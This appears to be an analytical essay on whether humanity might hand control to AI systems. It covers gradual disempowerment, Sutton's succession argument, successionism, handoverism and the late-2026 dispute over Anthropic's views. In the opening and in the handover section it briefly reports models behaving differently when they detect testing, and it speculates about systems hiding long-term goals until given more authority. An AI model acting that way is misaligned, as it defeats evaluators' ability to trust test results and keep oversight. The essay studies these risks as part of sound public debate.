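Persistent memory could make one of Narayanan and Kapoor's safeguards less reliable. A system that could pursue a goal for years might do excellent work in minor jobs until someone gave it more authority, so its good record would be weak evidence of what it would do next. The UK AI Security Institute searched more than 2,700 records of past tests for signs that models were deliberately hiding their abilities and found none, but in a few cases models noticed that they were being tested and behaved differently.

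## Whether people would hand over control by choice

An AI system that people trusted with power would not need to seize it. People could lose control gradually without meaning to, or hand it over deliberately.

### Drift

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues describe in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) how people could hand over control without intending to. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people vote, shop and protest, but also because these institutions need people. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. If AI systems can do all this more cheaply, people lose much of their influence, even if every system does exactly what its owner wants.

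Dean Ball, who heads OpenAI's strategic futures team, wrote OpenAI's essay *The Silent Consensus*, though he says its views are his own and not necessarily the company's. He imagines a company whose AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can, even with AI's help. Human managers only slow such a company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to stop interfering. If it starts out the same size as a rival run by people and grows by 5% a year relative to it, after 20 years it will be about 2.65 times as large (1.05²⁰). Owners who insist on human managers can keep them, but their share of the economy will shrink.

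Ball's *These Parchment Barriers* makes a similar argument about states. Rulers have always depended on the cooperation of soldiers, police, officials and taxpayers. Autonomous weapons, automated offices and revenue from data centres could end that dependence.

Suppose a government gets 80% of its revenue from people's work and spending and 20% from AI companies. If the first source shrinks by 3% a year and the second grows by 20%, people's share of the revenue after t years is

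80 × 0.97ᵗ / (80 × 0.97ᵗ + 20 × 1.2ᵗ)

It falls below half in the seventh year and to about 14% after 15 years. By then the government is more than three times as rich as before and could easily afford to treat its citizens well, but it has much less to lose if it doesn't.

Kulveit and colleagues expect culture to change in the same way, as AI systems write more of what people read and become people's companions. They also think the changes would reinforce one another. For example, a growing AI industry can lobby for lighter rules, and a government that depends on the industry's taxes has a reason to agree.

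People might keep control by owning the machines, but it is unclear whether a state that needed nobody's work or taxes would protect their ownership. Existing examples don't show what such a state would do. Governments look after pensioners, who don't work, but working people staff the courts and police that protect pensioners' property. Norway's government gets a large part of its income from oil and still answers to its voters, but Norway was a democracy before it had oil.

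Ownership of AI also affects who loses control. Stephen Casper, an incoming professor of public policy at Harvard, presents gradual disempowerment as his main scenario in an interview with Shapira, *This Harvard Prof Says AI Alignment Will BACKFIRE*. He worries less about rogue AI than about a handful of companies using powerful AI to weaken the public. That could be terrible for most people, but it wouldn't be succession, because a few people would still be in charge. However, those few would also face the competitive pressure in Ball's example.

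AI advisers could warn people that they were handing over control, but a warning might not be enough. Captains in an overfished sea may all know that the fish are running out, yet any captain who stops alone loses money. Laws can solve that kind of problem, but voters would have to get them passed while governments still depended on people.

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that the drift would go so far. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect that AI will take decades to transform the economy and that people's jobs will increasingly consist of controlling AI. Ball's example challenges the second prediction, because supervision costs money and a competitor can drop it. Their view seems strongest in fields such as medicine, where the law can require a responsible person, and weaker where nothing prevents a company from cutting its supervisors.

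People could also take jobs back from AI systems if they disliked the results, at least at first. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* explains that this gets harder because, if the systems perform well, nobody notices that people are losing the skills to replace them, and keeping trained people in reserve looks like a waste of money. Persistent memory would make the problem worse, since a system that had spent ten years running a ministry would hold information about it that no official had.

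### Sutton's four steps

Sutton's criticism of language models doesn't stop him from expecting other machines to succeed us. On Patel's podcast in September 2025, he gave a four-step argument that this is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They won't stop at the human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
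4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

The first step is true, but people can hold back a technology without a world government. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody has produced good evidence of having cloned a person. But cloning offers little military or commercial advantage, while AI offers a lot. Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. Nine countries have them, far fewer than many people feared in the 1960s, so restraint slowed their spread without stopping it.

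The second step is hard to dispute because it has no deadline, and brains show that intelligence is physically possible. The argument may not need this step, since companies have built models that can prove new theorems without understanding very well how those models work.

There is also no obvious reason why the human brain should be the limit of intelligence, so the third step is plausible if nobody prevents it. It therefore depends heavily on the first step.

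The fourth step of Sutton's argument is the weakest. LeCun points out that the cleverest person in a company often isn't the boss. Sutton's claim fits the history of species better than it fits companies, since people have far more power than chimpanzees. But chimpanzees never had control over how people developed, whereas companies design AI models, can test them before release and can keep a way to switch them off. Hendrycks' argument about competition partly supports Sutton's claim, because it explains why companies might stop using these controls.

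Even if each of the four steps had a 90% chance of being true given the ones before it, the conclusion would have about a 66% chance (0.9⁴), making succession likely but not inevitable. Sutton's conclusion also covers people who have augmented themselves with AI. If people with computer-assisted brains ran the future, many of us would call that a continuation of humanity.

Sutton also claims that people should welcome succession. He sees it as a great transition in the universe, from living things that copy themselves without understanding how they work to beings designed by other beings. He thinks we can choose to regard the machines as our offspring and be proud of them.

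None of Sutton's four steps shows that people should welcome succession by AI. Everyone will die, but that is no reason to be pleased about it or to stop treating the sick. Sutton offers separate reasons, but they depend on what the successors would be like. Patel replied that if we expected future generations of humans to be Nazis, we would be very worried about giving them power, even though they would be our descendants. Sutton compares the task to bringing up children, whom parents can teach good values without controlling how they live. The comparison is appealing, but AI successors would also replace other people's children, which most parents don't expect their own children to do.

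### A worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI research and publishing company, uses the term "worthy successor" for an AI so capable and morally valuable that people ought to prefer that it decide the future. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep developing new powers and kinds of experience. In the Vox article *Inside the movement of AI successionists*, Samuel describes a fringe but growing movement of people who want to build one. She reports on an invitation-only symposium where supporters argued for creating such an AI intentionally.

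The best argument for successionism appeals to impartiality. Most people now agree that someone's race doesn't affect how much their life matters, and a successionist would extend this to species. If there could be more machines than people, with much richer lives, a future full of machines might contain more of what is good.

The philosopher Bernard Williams rejected this way of thinking in *The Human Prejudice* (2006). He imagined wise and benevolent aliens who conclude that the universe would be better off without us, and he thought it reasonable to ask anyone who agreed with them whose side they were on. In his view, people judge from a human point of view because there is no cosmic one to adopt.

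Ball has defended a similar attitude, which he calls "human chauvinism". According to The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI*, he told an audience at Harvard in October 2026 that people are justified in keeping control of civilisation because they built it. The newspaper's critic agreed with his conclusion but complained that, without an account of virtue or value, he couldn't explain why human control was worth defending.

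That complaint would matter a lot if people had to justify themselves to a neutral judge, but Williams denied that there is one. Still, favouring one's own side has limits. Parents may spend their money on their own child, but they may not harm another child to help theirs. Similarly, if AI systems had interests, people could refuse to be replaced by them, but that wouldn't entitle people to mistreat them. People could also create such beings and keep control, so rich artificial lives could exist without succession.

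If AI systems have no experiences, a civilisation of machines could fill the galaxy with impressive projects that mattered to nobody, which Faggella himself would regard as a failure. Someone making the impartial argument would have something to weigh against human lives only if the machines had experiences.

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked 67 experts about this for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025). They defined a digital mind as a computer system with the capacity for subjective experience. The experts came from AI research, philosophy, forecasting and the study of digital minds. Their median estimates were:

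| Claim | Median probability |
|---|---|
| Digital minds are possible in principle | 90% |
| Somebody will have created one by 2030 | 20% |
| Somebody will have created one by 2100 | 65% |

People who study digital minds are probably more open to the idea than most researchers, so these figures may be too high for experts in general. But even this group thought it quite possible that no machine would meet Faggella's first condition by the end of the century. They also disagreed about whether digital minds would have good or bad lives on balance, which matters because a successor that suffered would hardly be worthy.

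Many of the experts expected that within ten years of the first digital mind, such minds could have as much capacity for welfare as billions of people. If that is right, society would have little time to decide how to treat them. The experts also expected digital minds to claim to be conscious and people to disagree about whether to believe them. Such a claim is weak evidence, because a model trained on human writing can describe feelings whether or not it has any. People could therefore hand the future to machines with no experiences because those machines described feelings convincingly.

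### The case for a benevolent handover

Most people who consider giving AI systems control don't want to replace humanity. In Astral Codex Ten's *Against Against Handover*, the blogger Scott Alexander distinguishes successionism, which would override human interests, from "handoverism", which would put AI systems in charge because they might serve those interests better. He opposes successionism but finds handoverism plausible.

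Alexander thinks of the state as a service provider. He argues that we would let robots collect the rubbish if they did it more safely and cleanly than people, and he sees no reason why legislators should be different. He describes five versions of a handover of control, from weakest to strongest.

The weakest form of handover Alexander discusses responds to the same danger as Ball's essay on states. Would-be tyrants currently need workers and soldiers, many of whom believe in democracy. If AI systems replace the soldiers, whoever gives the systems orders could use them to seize power. Alexander suggests making the military systems loyal to democracy itself instead of to any official. He admits this is already a kind of handover, since the government would ultimately depend on what the machines valued.

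In his second version, an AI can run for president. In the third, each citizen trains an AI representative that votes as the citizen would with more time and information, and the citizen can overrule it. In the strongest version, people build a godlike AI, make sure it is fully aligned with human interests, and ask it to arrange the world as it sees fit.

These proposals differ most in whether people could undo a mistake. Voters could remove an AI president at the next election, if the machines respected the result, but they could not remove a godlike AI. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist and writer, asks how anyone could establish that such a system was benevolent. Some models have behaved differently once they detected that they were being tested, which gives her doubt some support.

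Forethought published an argument that if people hand over control, they should choose AI systems that think carefully about ethics and change their minds, because other systems might lock in the moral mistakes of the 21st century. But a system free to revise its values could also decide that democracy was one of those mistakes. Alexander's loyal soldiers would be safer in that respect but worse at moral progress.

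### The dispute of November 2026

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes someone at a large AI company who saw no alternative to rule by an AI, which he hoped would be benevolent. He said this was not his preferred outcome but was much better than everyone dying. Teslo, who had been in San Francisco for three weeks when she published the essay, found that many people there regarded this as one of the better futures. She thought such a future left no clear role for democracy or for the consent of most of humanity.

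According to Michael Parekh's newsletter, Teslo estimates that 30–40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of handoverism, and that the share is higher among people in core roles inside them. She based the estimate on conversations rather than a random sample, and even a random sample of 40 people would have a margin of error of about 15 percentage points. The figure also seems to combine people who want a handover with people who are resigned to one, like the man she quoted. It is better evidence that the view is common than that 30–40% support a handover.

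Two weeks later, Axios reported that rival executives were objecting to a common view inside Anthropic. Mills (2026) wrote in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some employees thought humanity should safely hand authority to superintelligent systems in many cases, instead of fighting to keep it. They argued that once self-driving cars are safer than human drivers, refusing to let them drive leads to more deaths, and they thought the same would be true of other decisions.

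Mills also cited an old Anthropic slide with the words "utopia ruled by god in a box". Obsolete, a publication critical of the AI industry, attributes the slide to Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. In its longer quotation, the phrase appears in brackets inside a question about the company's vision for the next 5, 10 or 15 years. The slide shows that people at Anthropic had considered the idea, but it is weak evidence that the company plans it.

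Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. In the post, which NDTV Profit reproduced in full, he compared government by AI to autocracy. He wrote that autocrats have always claimed to make faster and better decisions than democracies, and that even if they were right, people should not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency.

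He also accused Axios of confusing government with the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He called his view of automation "mixed", since it can save lives but also destroy jobs too quickly. He didn't expect it to be safe for Claude to build new frontier models without meaningful human supervision. In his opinion, other AI companies sell similar products and differ from Anthropic mainly in their slogans.

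Some of his earlier remarks fit this distinction easily. In February he told the *New York Times* that people would want to turn "life-critical" cases over to AI, which is a claim about tasks. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he suggested that AI systems might one day distribute resources according to what they thought it made sense to reward in people. This fits less well, because deciding who gets what is a large part of government. But he offered the idea as one possibility and said the system could be based on human values.

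Connor Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, considers it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Parekh, for example, lists the co-founder Tom Brown among those who expect a "handoff". Mowshowitz found that Amodei's denial matched every public statement he knew Amodei had made. Both could be right, since Amodei may oppose a handover that some of his colleagues expect. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, says Axios stood by its report.

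Like Amodei, Altman and Alexandr Wang, Meta's top AI executive, opposed a handover, so the executives disagreed mostly about who was sincere. Castro reports that at a *New York Times* conference in November, Altman called gradually handing over society's future a "terrible idea" and said that people must stay in control. Wang wrote that "we should not be okay" with a handover, but that avoiding one would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path" (quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*).

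Amodei's distinction is clear when somebody decides who governs, but it is much less useful against drift, which happens entirely through automating tasks. A minister who follows an AI system's advice on every budget still governs in law. But if she can no longer understand the advice or get advice from anyone else, she has little practical ability to refuse it.

### Whether there is an alternative

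Mowshowitz argues that no company has a workable plan to avoid a handover. He writes that most of their leaders know people don't want one, but talk about democracy in the hope that somebody will work out the details later. He thinks every alternative to a handover would be worse, except not building superintelligent AI at all.

He gives credit to Boaz Barak, a computer scientist who wants people to use trusted AI systems to monitor the others. The trusted systems would have to stay ahead, and people would have to keep untrustworthy ones too weak to endanger the world. Barak says the present path won't achieve this. His plan needs a limit on the pace of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

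The Harvard Salient reports that Ball has proposed limiting what AI systems can do, restricting information about AI to a trusted few and perhaps nationalising the industry. Its critic thinks this would produce a government-run monopoly. People would stay in control, but perhaps only a very small number of them, which is the outcome Ball, Casper and Alexander all fear.

Mowshowitz's conclusion depends on the assumption that people can't reliably control something much more intelligent than themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor would reject that assumption, since they consider superintelligence, as usually described, an incoherent idea. His challenge is serious for anyone who accepts the assumption, and the executives didn't answer it in their November statements.

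Obsolete argues that Amodei's appeal to democracy starts too late. It says a legitimate process would start with the question of whether to build a technology that can replace human labour, and that any public would be unlikely to vote for it. It accepts that people might reasonably hand particular decisions to machines that decide better, but objects to a small group of technologists making that choice for everyone, permanently.

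### What the public wants

Williams writes that handover is extremely unpopular with the general public. The available polls suggest the same, though they don't measure views on handover directly. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, Mowshowitz cites a national poll in which nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development. He also quotes the pollster David Shor, who found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

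However, AI ranked 22nd of 39 issues in importance to voters in Shor's data, about level with crime, although it was rising fast. Mowshowitz himself suspected that feelings in such polls would look weaker after adjusting for how important voters considered the issue.

Someone who wants slower AI development might still accept an AI judge for parking fines, or the AI representative Alexander describes, which a citizen can overrule. Pollsters could learn more by describing several kinds of handover, saying whether voters could reverse each one, and asking about them separately, because the answers might differ a lot.

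In a *New York Times* essay, which Таралеж published in Bulgarian, Ezra Klein imagines offering Americans a button that would make China the dominant power forever, so far ahead that they could never catch up or even understand it. In return, they would get new medicines, cheap energy and comfortable lives without work. He writes that the technologists' utopia is the same bargain, with AI in China's place. Many Americans would presumably refuse partly because of how they feel about China, so the comparison may exaggerate their resistance to AI, but it makes clear that the choice would be permanent.

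If control passes to AI gradually, people will never face a single decision about whether to hand it over. Someone could tell a pollster that humans must stay in charge, then choose the cheaper AI accountant, the faster AI doctor and the pension fund that no longer employs any managers. A large majority against handover would prevent gradual succession only if voters turned their preference into laws limiting what they and their employers could delegate to AI.
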